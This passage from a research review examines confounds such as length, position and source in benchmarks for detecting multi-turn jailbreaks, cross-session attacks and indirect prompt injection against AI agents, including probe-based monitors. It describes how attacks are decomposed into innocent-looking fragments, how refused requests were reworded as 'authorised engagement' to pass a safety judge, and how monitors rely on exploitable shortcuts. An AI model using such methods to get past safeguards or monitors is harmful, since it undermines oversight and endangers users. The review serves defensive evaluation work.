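and the filtered test measures only *b*. On XGuard-Train, *b* is 7.9%. If the classifiers had flagged 10% of the harmless dialogues and the detector had made mistakes on 60% of those, the full rate would be about 13%. The paper doesn't report how many dialogues GPT-4o had to rewrite, so nobody can work out the real figure.

The filter is also stricter than the rule for the attacks. An attack counts as successful when two of the three classifiers flag the model's reply, but a single flag is enough to discard a benign dialogue, so the remaining benign dialogues contain no flags. The paper reports that the alarm comes on average 1.11 turns before the target complies if compliance requires two flags, and 1.53 turns after if it requires one. The first flag in an attack therefore typically appears about 2.6 turns before a second classifier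 agrees, which is around the second turn in conversations of about five turns.

A detector that ran the same three classifiers and flagged a conversation as soon as any of them flagged a turn would catch every attack that meets the two-flag definition. Its false-positive rate would be exactly zero, because the negatives were chosen for having no flagged turns. On average, it would also flag attacks earlier than the detector in the paper. These results would not show how it performs on harmless conversations in general.

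*SafeDream* leaves the three classifiers out of its comparison, which avoids this absurd result. But it trains its own detector to predict the share of the three that flag each turn, so the more closely the detector imitates them, the fewer false alarms it raises on this test. The rival detectors had no such training. One of them, WildGuard, flagged 22.4% of the benign dialogues in the XGuard-Train test. The test had excluded dialogues with any turn flagged by one of the three classifiers, but not dialogues that WildGuard would flag.

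Filtering can also bring back a length difference. Longer dialogues have more turns that might be flagged, so repeated rewriting favours shorter ones whenever GPT-4o has some freedom over length. It probably also favours blander dialogues, so the topic match is likely to be weakest on the most dangerous topics, where a fair comparison would be most useful.

A better use for the classifiers would be to sort the negatives. A person could read the flagged dialogues, discard the harmful ones and keep the rest as a separate, harder group. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) reports results in roughly this way. Its benchmark, CSTM-Bench, covers attacks spread over many sessions with an AI agent, and gives each agent a role with written limits, such as a customer-support agent that must not reveal internal systems. The benign scenarios are either "pristine", which are easy, or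 "hard", which contain realistic activity that could be mistaken for an attack on the same role. The paper reports a separate false-positive rate for each group, so good results on the easy group can't hide bad ones on the hard group. The rates are rough because each of the benchmark's two parts has only 54 scenarios, and Azarafrooz says the rates don't describe production traffic.

### One agent for both kinds of dialogue

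Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, come closest to using the same generator for both classes. Their Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign dialogues in chemistry and cybersecurity. They adapted an existing attack program, the CKA agent, which splits a harmful goal into questions that look innocent one by one. A dialogue takes shape as follows:

1. The agent starts from a goal. Each domain has 200 harmful goals and 200 benign ones, all from the WildJailbreak collection.
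2. It proposes several possible next questions and puts each of them to the target model, GPT-5.2.
3. A judge model decides whether the answers along each branch are now enough to achieve the goal. If not, the agent continues from the most promising branch and abandons those that ended in refusals or empty answers.
4. Once the answers are enough, the search stops. The path from the first question to the last becomes the dialogue.

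They ran this to produce up to 20 dialogues per goal. In a harmful dialogue, the last turn is labeled as the one at which harm becomes possible. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked that the information was sufficient to cause harm at that turn but not one turn earlier. Benign dialogues have no such turn.

Both classes use the same agent, target and search. Only the goal and the judge's instructions differ. The judge rates harmful dialogues on whether they achieve the harm and benign ones on whether they answer the question. The search also abandons branches that end in refusals, which removes an obvious clue to the class, because a target refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones.

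Shen and colleagues discarded dialogues with only one turn, but they didn't match turn counts or ask for a particular number. Benign and attack dialogues both end when the agent reaches its goal, which avoids the fault in PsychoPass, where every failure ran to the limit. But how long this takes depends on the goal, and GPT-5.2 presumably answers harmless questions more readily, so benign dialogues may finish sooner. The paper gives no turn or token counts by class and no length-only baseline, so this can't be checked without the data.

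The goals aren't paired by topic either. One published attack aims to create a phishing site that steals cryptocurrency. The benign example alongside it starts with a request to define drug trafficking and moves to kinship networks and migration. That example is probably in the chemistry half because the sorting prompt counted drugs as chemistry. Although the negatives share some vocabulary with the attacks as a group, a detector could partly separate the two by learning that sociology is safe.

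### What counting turns would score on MTID

The task in MTID is to stop a conversation at the right moment, so its length-only baseline differs from the usual one. A monitor checks each reply before the user sees it and either passes it or ends the conversation by blocking it. The benign score is the share of benign dialogues that the monitor never blocks. For an attack in which harm becomes possible at turn *t*, the monitor gets full credit for blocking at *t*, *k*/*t* for blocking at an earlier turn *k*, and none for blocking later or never. The paper also uses stricter versions of this rule. The summary figure, which the paper calls F1, is the harmonic mean of the benign score and the average credit on attacks.

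A monitor that only counts turns would block every conversation at some fixed turn. Suppose that conversations in both classes are equally likely to have two, three, four or five turns, and that the monitor blocks at turn four.

- Benign dialogues with two or three turns end before the monitor acts, so the benign score is 0.50.
- Attacks that succeed at turn four earn full credit, those that succeed at turn five earn 4/5, and the rest earn nothing. The average is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.45.

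The F1 is about 0.47. Shen and colleagues tested 13 monitors that had no training on MTID, including prompted versions of GPT-5.2 and several safety classifiers, and 11 scored lower. The example shows that counting can still have some value on this measure when lengths are equal, and that the published scores are hard to interpret without a counting baseline. Its lengths are made up, so it doesn't show that counting would outperform those monitors on the real data.

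Shen and colleagues' own monitor, TurnGate, is a four-billion-parameter model trained on MTID. It scored 0.699, so it is unlikely to be only counting turns. It blocked 16.6% of the benign dialogues, and it blocked 41.4% of the attacks at the right turn and 40.9% too early. Shen and colleagues kept all dialogues from the same goal in the same part of the data, so memorising goals does not help the monitor. As a result, the test set has only about 60 benign goals, each repeated in up to 20 dialogues, and the 16.6% is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent dialogues.

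### Whether TurnGate works beyond its generator

Shen and colleagues also trained TurnGate on one domain and tested it on the other, with the agent and the procedure unchanged.

| Trained on | Tested on | Benign dialogues blocked | Attacks missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 2.6% | 11.8% | 0.795 |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 26.1% | 41.2% | 0.578 |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 7.1% | 20.8% | 0.745 |
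| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 13.7% | 50.3% | 0.543 |

In chemistry, switching the training domain raised the false-positive rate tenfold. Much of what TurnGate learns must therefore be specific to a subject. Some of that is legitimate, because deciding when someone knows enough to make a poison takes knowledge of chemistry. But TurnGate may also be learning the difference in topics between the harmful and benign goals.

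TurnGate reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although its training dialogues came from GPT-5.2. With harmful requests from three other benchmarks, it reduced the success rate in 10 of 12 categories. It also helped against a different attack program, though less than on MTID.

These results are encouraging, but they measure only missed attacks. A monitor that blocked every conversation would reduce the attack success rate to zero in all of these tests. Shen and colleagues report no false-positive rates on benign dialogues from another generator, and those rates could easily be much higher, given what happened when only the subject changed. They acknowledge that TurnGate may reflect regularities of the simulated attacker.

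### Real logs against invented ones in FragBench

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam et al., 2026) studies attacks that a user spreads over separate sessions, each too innocent to flag by itself. This adds another kind of length, the number of sessions in a chain. The attacks are based on reports of 24 real hacking and fraud campaigns. Claude Opus split each campaign into 4 to 16 fragments, each of which became the request for one session, and Claude Haiku helped disguise the wording. An AI agent then carried out the requests in a sandbox with working tools and simulated targets, and the detectors learn from logs of its actions.

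Running thousands of harmless tasks in the same way would have been expensive, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the benign logs, including made-up file contents and tool output. The two sets of logs therefore come from very different generators, since only the attack logs record software that actually ran.

Mehta and colleagues report that their first benign sessions were all independent, so every chain had a length of one, and the two classes were "almost trivially separable". They then generated benign chains to match the attack chains, which have a median length of eight. Because of a bug, too many of the benign chains have exactly eight sessions, and the others have between seven and fourteen.

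The median chain lengths now match, but only attacks have 4 to 6 sessions, or 15 or 16. Long attacks may be common. The corpus has 25,400 fragments in 2,400 versions of the campaigns, an average of 10.6 per version. If the median of eight describes the same chains, the shorter 12 campaigns have at most eight fragments each, so the longer 12 must average at least 13. In that case, a rule that flags unusually short and unusually long chains would catch many attacks with few false alarms. The ordinary AUROC for chain length could miss this because short and long attacks shift it in opposite directions.

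The amount of text also had to be corrected, because the first benign logs contained only very short files. Mehta and colleagues then made sure that the largest files matched the attacks' maximum "in at least some cases", which pushed some generations past the model's limit of 64,000 tokens. The final prompt gives target sizes for each tool. For example, most file reads should return 200 to 1,500 bytes, with one to four reads per chain returning 5,000 to 15,000. The generated text may miss these targets, because language models are not good at hitting byte counts. Mehta and colleagues say that they matched the properties they thought of and left a full audit to future work.

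The detectors can use any mismatch directly, because their inputs include the size of every request and response and each event's position in its session. A classifier with only these inputs would show how well size and position alone separate attacks from benign dialogues, but the paper doesn't include one. It reports F1 scores between 0.878 and 0.956 for seven detectors, four of which use the graph of links between events. These high scores are unsurprising when the dialogues come from such different sources.

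The scores also cover single events (one tool call or one result), not whole chains. The smallest campaign allows a rough estimate of the false-positive rate, because nearly all its test events are benign and accuracy there is close to the share of benign events that a detector does not flag. That accuracy is 94.7% for the best detector and about 84.5% for two of the weakest, so the false-positive rate per event is about 5% at best. A chain's score is the highest score of any event in it, and an eight-session attack chain has around 60 events. If benign chains are similar in length and errors are independent, about 96% of benign chains would contain at least one false alarm. Errors surely cluster, so the real figure should be lower, but the paper gives no false-positive rate for chains.

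In FragBench, a program also rewrote refused attack fragments, for instance by adding that the work was part of an authorised engagement, for up to ten rounds until a safety judge accepted them. The benign logs did not go through this step. The seven detectors don't read the text, so the rewriting can't affect them, but a text classifier trained on these data may learn to detect rewritten prompts rather than attacks.

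### Hard negatives added to mixed sources

Hu and colleagues combined existing collections of attacks and ordinary chats, then generated more of both, including benign dialogues that resemble attacks in structure. They didn't try to match the generators of the attacks and the benign dialogues. The table groups the 24 sources of their 14,038 test conversations. Lengths are in messages, so a question and its reply count as two.

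| Source | Class | Conversations | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (synthetic chats) | Safe | 2,937 | 4–14 |
| WildChat | Safe | 2,800 | 4–86 |
| Other collections | Safe | 1,199 | 4–72 |
| Generated for the benchmark | Safe | 1,246 | 4–102 |
| Existing attack collections | Jailbreak | 2,645 | 4–26 |
| Generated, gradual escalation | Jailbreak | 1,695 | 4–32 |
| Generated, one harmful message inserted late | Jailbreak | 729 | 9–31 |
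| Generated, harmful final request | Jailbreak | 469 | 7–15 |
| Generated, prompt injection | Jailbreak | 318 | 2–12 |

No source supplies conversations to both classes, so a classifier that could identify the source of every conversation would have an AUROC of 1.0. Even a classifier that recognised only generated conversations would have an AUROC of about 0.70, because they make up 55% of the jailbreaks and 15% of the safe dialogues. Hu and colleagues include 111 cipher attacks from the team behind TomGibbs but none of the benign counterparts. Including those would have been an easy way to get both classes from the same source.

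Their training data come partly from the same collections, including UltraChat and WildChat. They removed any test conversation that shared an opening or an ending with a training conversation. This stops the detector from memorising text, but it can still learn what each collection looks like. That may partly explain why it caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks, while Claude Opus 4.7, which had no training on these sources, caught 78.3%.

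The results of a simpler detector fit this explanation. This detector averages the representations of all the messages, ignoring their order, and still has an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.987 for the full model. Most of the separation therefore doesn't depend on how a conversation develops. The averages could reflect harmful content, which would be fine, or the style of the source.

Length is only partly controlled. The safe dialogues all have at least four messages, so any shorter conversation is a jailbreak. About a fifth of the jailbreaks (1,194) come from sources whose conversations all have at least nine messages. Hu and colleagues also remove the assistant's last reply before scoring a conversation, which can widen the difference in length. One set of 390 safe dialogues has exactly four messages each, so the detector receives three. A set of 75 attacks has exactly five messages each,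 the last from the user, so the detector receives all five. The gap between these two sets therefore grows from one message to two.

The benchmark includes 278 long harmless dialogues to correct for length bias. Its overall false-positive rate is 2.8%, or about 230 false alarms among 8,182 safe conversations. That rate would be the same even if all 230 came from those 278 dialogues. Separate rates for each source, as Azarafrooz separates easy and hard scenarios, would show whether the correction worked, but the tables list only what each source contains.

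Hu and colleagues examined which messages the detector weights most heavily. In 500 jailbreaks and 500 safe dialogues, the weight on late messages was much larger for jailbreaks, up to 16 times as large at message 21. They conclude that the detector has learned to detect escalation. But a six-message dialogue has no message 21 to weight. If the averages count missing messages as zero, and the safe dialogues are shorter, the ratio would rise with position even for a detector that weighted every message in a conversation equally. They required at least four messages but didn't match the two groups on length, so the pattern could come from escalation, length or both.

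## Prompt-injection probes tested against the same conversation without the injection

Shen and colleagues had to invent benign dialogues to compare with their attacks. AI agents make a closer match possible, because a researcher can run the same task twice and plant the attack in only one run. Kaan Kale and Sriram Vishwanath did this with six open models in their October 2026 preprint, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*.

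An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. To pay a bill, for example, it opens the file, reads the amount and makes the transfer. An indirect prompt injection reaches the agent through something it reads, such as a bill with an added line telling it to send money to a different account. Kale and Vishwanath cite such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which one email was enough to extract internal data without the user clicking anything.

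Kale and Vishwanath count text in a tool's output as an injection if it asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. An email asking the user to bring a laptop to a workshop therefore contains an instruction but is not an injection.

Developers often screen every tool output with a fast filter and send whatever it flags to a slower check, such as a second language model, which takes about a second per item. A false alarm from the filter triggers one extra check but doesn't block anything.

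### Linear probes and the standard test

A linear probe is an attractive choice for the fast filter. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The probe takes the hidden state **h** at the last token before the agent's reply, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

z = **w** · **h** + b

The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns z into the estimated probability that the agent has just read an injection. By default, the probe flags an injection when p is above 0.5. Training sets the weights **w** and the constant b without changing the model. The model already computes **h**, so the probe adds almost no computation.

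Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained prompt-injection probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents working in banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking. Each example is a point at which the agent is about to act, which Kale and Vishwanath call a moment. One turn can contain many moments, because an agent may call several tools before it answers the user.

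The label is 1 if the latest tool output contains injected text and 0 if it does not, whether or not the agent obeys the injection. On eight models, the probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 in applications they had not been trained on, with new attack wordings and new instructions to the agent. Dong and colleagues chose the layer for each model by its score on this same test, which slightly inflates the scores.

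In what Kale and Vishwanath call the standard evaluation, the negatives are other moments of attacked runs, either before the injection arrives or after it, when the agent reads an ordinary tool output. This matches the two classes on agent and task, but the positives and negatives still come from different moments, and the positives contain extra text.

### Seven numbers that nearly solve the test

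Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven features that can be computed without access to the model. Four describe position: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all the tool outputs together.

This baseline scored between 0.91 and 0.98, against 0.97 to 1.00 for the standard probes. The four position numbers alone scored between 0.80 and 0.86. Text length accounted for the rest of the baseline's score, because an injection usually makes the tool output longer.

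Part of the position score is easy to explain. At the first moment of every run, the agent has read only the user's request, so there can't be an injection in a tool output. If these moments make up a share *q* of the negatives, the rule "the latest message is a tool output" gets them all right and ties on the rest, which gives

AUROC = q + ½(1 − q) = (1 + q)/2

The training data has about three negatives for every positive. If an attacked run averages about one injected moment, a third of the negatives are first moments and this rule scores about 0.67. The other position numbers can improve on that score because AgentDojo's injections appear at predictable points in a task.

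To check for shortcuts, Dong and colleagues compared the probe's scores on the training data with its scores on unfamiliar applications and attacks. The gap narrowed as the training set grew, which they took as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts. But this comparison can't reveal shortcuts that also work on unfamiliar data, such as position. When Kale and Vishwanath trained the seven-number baseline on two applications and tested it on the other two, it still scored between 0.91 and 0.96.

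None of this proves that the probes use position. It does mean that a score of 0.97 on this test can't rule it out.

### An earlier result with a web agent

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found a more extreme case four months earlier. They replayed 80 recorded web-browsing sessions, each with one injected step, through one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads both text and screenshots. They put the injection in a visible banner, in the page's accessibility tree (the kind of text description that screen readers use) or in a tool's output, and trained a probe for each location.

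They also trained a baseline on four numbers: the step number, the total number of steps, the prompt length, and the difference in prompt length from the same step without the injection.

| Place of the injection | Probe on hidden states | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Visible banner | 0.998 | 0.614 |
| Accessibility tree | 0.705 | 1.000 |
| Tool output | 0.771 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores come from the fourth number, which is zero for every clean step and positive whenever an injection adds text. Any threshold between zero and the smallest increase therefore separates the classes. Li and colleagues point out that a deployed monitor could not compute this number, because it has no clean copy of the conversation to compare with. A monitor could compute all seven of Kale and Vishwanath's numbers during a live run, so their baseline is a more realistic warning even though its scores are lower.

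The banner adds almost no tokens to the prompt, so length can't explain the probe's score of 0.998 there. Li and colleagues tested other explanations by changing the banner's content while keeping its position, font and colour. The probe separated malicious banners from blank ones almost perfectly (0.990), but it did no better than chance at separating them from banners of scrambled letters (0.489). Most of the 0.998 therefore seems to come from whether there is a banner with text in it.

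The probe scored 0.718 against harmless instructions such as a tip to press the Help icon, and it scored the malicious banner higher than the banner's harmless counterpart in 18 of 20 sessions. The probe may therefore respond partly to meaning, although there were only five harmless instructions. In the other two places, the probes ranked harmless text of roughly the same length above the attacks, with scores of about 0.36.

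Li and colleagues devised these controls after seeing the 0.998 result. The test set had only 20 sessions, so the interval around the 0.489 result runs from 0.33 to 0.65. They recommended retraining probes with harmless content in the same place as the attack, and Kale and Vishwanath then did something similar for text agents.

### Clean twins, look-alikes and two other test cases

Kale and Vishwanath start from attacks that use one particular wording, a formatted block that claims to be an important message from the user. At the same moment of the same task, they replace the block with four alternatives:

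- A clean twin comes from a run with no injection. The probe should not flag it.
- A look-alike keeps the block's formatting, greeting and signature but contains a harmless notice, such as the new time of a meeting. The probe should not flag it either.
- A harmless instruction is a plain sentence addressed to a human reader, like the one about the laptop. The probe should leave this alone too.
- A plain-text attack is the attacker's request without the formatting. The probe should flag it.

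To check how closely each attacked conversation matches its clean twin, the injections were inserted into clean runs from four of the models. In 85% to 89% of the pairs, the result matched the attacked conversation token for token. In the remaining pairs, the two runs had usually diverged before the injection, so the match is looser.

"Without the injection" doesn't always mean that the rest of the text is the same. In the published banking example, the injection takes the place of the bill's line items and payment details. The clean twin therefore contains text that the attack lacks, including a request for a bank transfer. (That request isn't an injection, because the user asked the agent to pay the bill.)

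### How much length still reveals

With position equal, the seven-number baseline's score fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when injected conversations were compared with the same conversations without the injection. The score stayed above 0.5 because an injection usually adds more text than it replaces.

The remaining score can be this low even though nearly every attack should be longer than its own twin, because AUROC compares each attack with every twin, and tool outputs vary a lot in length. For example, if an injection adds 120 tokens to outputs of 100, 500 and 3,000 tokens, the attacked versions have 220, 620 and 3,120 tokens. Each is longer than its own twin, but the attack is longer in only six of the nine possible comparisons, so length scores 0.67. For their fourth number, Li and colleagues compared each step only with its own clean copy, which is why it was 1.000.

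The baseline scored between 0.59 and 0.65 against look-alikes, which add text of a similar but evidently not identical length. Kale and Vishwanath could have reduced the difference in length further by choosing notices with the same number of tokens as each attacker's request.

Look-alikes are also needed because a detector that recognises only the attack's formatting will do very well against clean twins. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output. In applications it hadn't seen, it separated attacks from their clean twins with a median AUROC of 1.00, but it also scored most look-alikes higher than their clean twins.

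### What the standard probes flagged

Kale and Vishwanath first trained probes using Dong and colleagues' method and tested them on these cases in two settings. In the "seen applications" setting, the training data covered the same four applications as the test cases but mostly different user tasks. In the "new applications" setting, they trained on two of the four applications and tested on the other two.

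The standard probes had clearly learned something about injections, since they ranked attacks above clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87 in seen applications and 0.90 in new ones. But at the default threshold they flagged a median 80% of the clean twins in seen applications, along with 98% of the look-alikes and 90% of the harmless instructions.

The paper attributes the false alarms on twins mainly to position, but its deployment figures suggest another cause. The standard probes flagged about 30% of all normal tool outputs in the clean runs, compared with 80% of the clean twins, although neither group contains an injection. Twins come from the points where an injection would have arrived, so they differ from other outputs in position, but also in what the agent has just read. It has typically opened something an outsider could have written, such as an email or a file, whereas other outputs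 include routine confirmations that an action went through. A probe could have learned to flag any output that contains outside text.

The case for clean twins still holds, because they match the tool and its output as well as the position and so would expose either shortcut. But "position" may be too narrow a name for what the probes learned.

### Retraining with matched negatives

For every attack that used the formatted block, Kale and Vishwanath then added two matched negatives to the training data, the attack's clean twin and a look-alike. They also added every other moment of the clean runs as negatives, and plain-text attacks as positives, so that formatting alone would not predict the label.

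The training set already had between 17,000 and 24,000 examples, depending on the model, and these additions enlarged it by only about 10%. The new twins came from fewer than 140 distinct moments. Mishra and colleagues penalised their network for encoding the turn number, but this training procedure has no such penalty and relies on the data to make position less useful.

The table gives the median share of each test case that the probes flagged at the default threshold. The standard and retrained probes differ in training method as well as data, so the middle column shows the new classifier trained on the old data.

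| Test case | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seen applications** | | | |
| Clean twins | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alikes | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| **New applications** | | | |
| Clean twins | 70% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes | 94% | 81% | 10% |
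| Harmless instructions | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 95% | 89% | 58% |

The new classifier, which uses stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights), accounts for about a third of the drop from 80% to 17%. The new data accounts for the rest, from 59% to 17%. For look-alikes, nearly all of the improvement comes from the data. The median AUROC against clean twins in seen applications rose from 0.87 to 0.92 with the new classifier, and then to 0.98 with the new data. These improvements were not visible in the standard evaluation, where every version scored close to 1.00.

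No probe was trained on harmless instructions, so the 33% is probably the best indication of how the retrained probe responds to ordinary text that contains an instruction.

### The benefit at a realistic threshold

Most developers would not use the default threshold. If 1% of tool outputs contain an attack, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs in seen applications to the slower check, and the retrained probe would send 74,000. At one second per check, this would take about 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 hours for the retrained one.

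The comparison changed when Kale and Vishwanath set a stricter threshold, one that flags 1% of the normal tool outputs in the training applications. Both probes then needed about 20,000 checks per million outputs. The standard probe caught a median 79% of successful attacks (those the agent obeyed), and the retrained probe caught 95%. But the new classifier caught 91% when trained on the old data, and training it on the new data clearly helped for only one of the six models.

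At this threshold, matched negatives help mainly with look-alikes. The retrained probe flagged 2% of them, compared with 22% for the standard probe and 44% for the new classifier trained on the old data. It flagged 12% of harmless instructions, hardly better than the standard probe's 14%. The twins flagged at the default threshold are good evidence of what the standard probes had learned, but they overstate how often one would raise false alarms in use.

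### Which additions mattered

Kale and Vishwanath also added each type of example separately, using the same classifier and layer. The three false-alarm columns below are for seen applications at the default threshold. The last column gives the share of successful attacks caught in new applications at the stricter threshold.

| Added to the standard data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Attacks caught |
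|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 85% | 76% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% | 91% |
| As many clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% | 86% |
| Every clean-run moment, once each | 26% | 91% | 54% | 97% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% | 74% |
| Plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% | 87% | 77% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% | 78% |
| Everything | 17% | 11% | 33% | 82% |

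Clean twins and look-alikes reduce different kinds of false alarms. Twins cut false alarms on other twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flags 89% of look-alikes. Look-alikes cut that figure to 12%, but the probe still flags more than a third of the twins. More clean data explains only part of the twins' effect. In the third row, the same number of clean moments from elsewhere in the runs reduced false alarms on twins only to 45%, probably because the standard negatives already included many similar moments.

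Plain-text attacks contributed little. They raised the share of plain-text attacks caught in seen applications from 92% to 96%, and slightly raised false alarms.

The full recipe does less well in the last column, which covers new applications. A probe trained with only the clean runs added caught 97% of successful attacks there, while one trained with everything added caught 82%. Adding look-alikes to the clean twins lowered the figure from 91% to 78%. Training on look-alikes makes a probe rely less on formatting, which is one of the few things that attacks in different applications share.

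The ablation results don't include how many normal outputs from new applications each version flagged at this threshold, so some of the 97% could come from extra false alarms. Still, a developer who expects few harmless messages that look like injections might do better with clean runs alone.

### Detection in new applications

The share of plain-text attacks flagged fell from 95% to 58% partly because the retrained probe's scores are lower overall in new applications, so fewer attacks reach the threshold. Its ranking of plain-text attacks against clean twins improved from 0.78 to 0.85, and a lower threshold would recover some of the missed attacks. Developers would need some way to choose that threshold, and in a new application they may have no attacks to test it on.

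To keep differences in threshold from affecting the comparison, Kale and Vishwanath also measured how many formatted attacks each probe caught when it flagged exactly 5% of the clean twins. The results for new applications varied greatly between models.

| Model | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 90% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30% | 49% | 82% |
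| gpt-oss-20b | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 59% | 62% | 54% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 62% | 58% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 26% | 31% |

The new data made a large difference only for Gemma. On Qwen3.5, even the retrained probe missed more than two thirds of the attacks. Training on three applications instead of two hardly changed the ranking.

With the threshold instead set to flag 1% of normal outputs in the new application, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the retrained probe caught 74%. Kale and Vishwanath explain that most clean twins score below this strict threshold, so the shortcut causes few false alarms, while most successful attacks still score above it.

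Many of the attacks that the retrained probe missed would have done no harm, because the agent did not obey them. On four of the six models, the agent obeyed a far smaller share of the missed attacks than of the caught ones. On Qwen3.5, for example, it obeyed 8% of the missed attacks and 49% of the caught ones.

### Reused attacker accounts

In AgentDojo, all the banking attacks that ask for money use one account number, and the attacks in the workspace and travel applications use one email address. A probe can learn these strings, and clean twins and look-alikes don't discourage this because they don't contain them.

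Reusing an account from the training attacks could inflate the results in seen applications. The retrained probe did nearly as well there on attacker tasks it hadn't trained on, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99 against clean twins, but those new tasks can still use the familiar account. Kale and Vishwanath acknowledge the problem but did not test with fresh accounts. Changing the account in each test attack would be a simple way to measure how much the probe depends on that string.

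They say the new applications share none of these strings with the training applications, and the retrained probe still had a median AUROC of 0.92 on the new ones. Their wording leaves it unclear whether workspace and travel use the same email address. If they do, that address would appear in both the training and test data in four of the six splits of the applications.

The word-counting filter shows roughly how well attacks can be detected from text alone. With matched negatives, its median AUROC for plain-text attacks against clean twins was 0.95 in seen applications and 0.78 in new ones. The probe's median fell less, from 0.98 to 0.85. Account strings may explain part of both drops, but the attackers' requests also differ between applications.

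For the formatted attacks, the filter separated attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe did, with a median AUROC of 0.99 in both settings. But its threshold, set on the training applications, transferred poorly to new ones, where the filter caught 38% of successful attacks, compared with 82% for the probe. Hidden states therefore seem to offer an advantage, but these tests can't show that a probe needs to represent the idea of an injection to score well on AgentDojo.

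### Look-alikes from other sources

The training and test look-alikes came from separate halves of a pool of 80 sentences, but both used the same formatted block, which made the test look-alikes easier for the retrained probe than unfamiliar ones. Kale and Vishwanath also put harmless notices behind two other attack openings, "TODO:" and a fake system-message header. In seen applications, the retrained probe flagged 49% of these notices, compared with 11% of the look-alikes in the familiar block. Its training data included the other two openings only in attacks, so the probe could still rely on their formatting as a shortcut.

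*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found a similar limit in detectors that read single prompts instead of hidden states. The best detector had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged 31% of 872 benign prompts on security-related topics from public collections. Adding hand-designed benign look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on other hand-designed look-alikes, but the false-alarm rate on the public prompts stayed far above the 10% target, even with more look-alikes. Shire and Kim haven't tested whether training on benign prompts from the public collections would work better.

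Kale and Vishwanath's controls have the same weakness, because all their runs come from one simulated benchmark. Real emails and web pages contain many kinds of instructions that a pool of 80 notices won't cover.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, match their examples more closely. They have Claude rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one that keeps as many of its words as possible. They then put both versions into the same email, web page or tool output, taken unchanged from agent benchmarks. During generation, they also track words that keep appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless versions, and use those words in the opposite version in later pairs. The two examples in a pair share their position, formatting and most of their text, so length should reveal very little about which one is harmful.

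The label in this dataset records whether the embedded request is harmful, and both examples contain a request that the user didn't make. A probe trained on these labels would learn to classify an injected instruction to forward an ordinary email as harmless, though Kale and Vishwanath would count that instruction as an attack.

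## Length and source in datasets of manipulation, deception and social engineering

Some conversational attacks target a person instead of a model, or hide what the questioner is after. In datasets of human dialogue, the manipulative and harmless examples often come from the same source, because a film or television series contains both kinds of scene. This removes much of the source confound. But none of the five detection studies below reports a length-only baseline, so it is unknown whether length helps distinguish the two classes.

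### Film scenes and reality television

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,000 two-person dialogues from film scripts. Three students judged whether each one contained mental manipulation, meaning language that controls someone's thoughts or feelings for the speaker's benefit. The dialogues average 6.5 utterances, with a standard deviation of 5.3. An utterance is one speaker's line, so the average is a little over three turns of two lines each.

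The negatives are better than a random sample of film scenes because a phrase search or a classifier had already flagged every one as suspicious. Wang and colleagues searched a corpus of scripts for 175 phrases such as "you are too sensitive" and trained a classifier to find more candidates. The students then labeled 2,818 of the final dialogues manipulative and 1,182 not manipulative.

The film a scene comes from could still be a confound. The characters are all renamed "Person1" and "Person2", but the data is split at random, so scenes from the same thriller can be in both the training and test sets. If most of that film's scenes are manipulative, a model that recognises its style has an advantage. Splitting by film would prevent this.

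Wang and colleagues report the emotions in each class but give lengths only for the dataset as a whole. Manipulative dialogues may be longer, because one manipulative line is enough for a positive label and a longer dialogue has more chances to contain one. If each utterance were manipulative with the same probability, independently of the rest, that probability would have to be about 17% for 70% of dialogues with 6.5 utterances to be positive. Then 31% of two-utterance dialogues and 89% of twelve-utterance dialogues would be positive. Manipulative lines surely cluster, so the real effect should be weaker. The difference in length would also be natural rather than a confound.

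The published detectors beat trivial rules by so little that even a weak length signal would matter. In the version of the dataset restricted to unanimous labels, 68% of the test dialogues are manipulative, so always answering "yes" gives 68% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted without examples, reached 66%. The best fine-tuned model, Llama-2-13B, reached 77%, and length might account for some of its nine-point lead over always answering "yes". GPT-4 Turbo wasn't trained on these dialogues, so it couldn't have learned a length pattern from them, but a prompted model may still be more likely to answer "yes" to a longer text.

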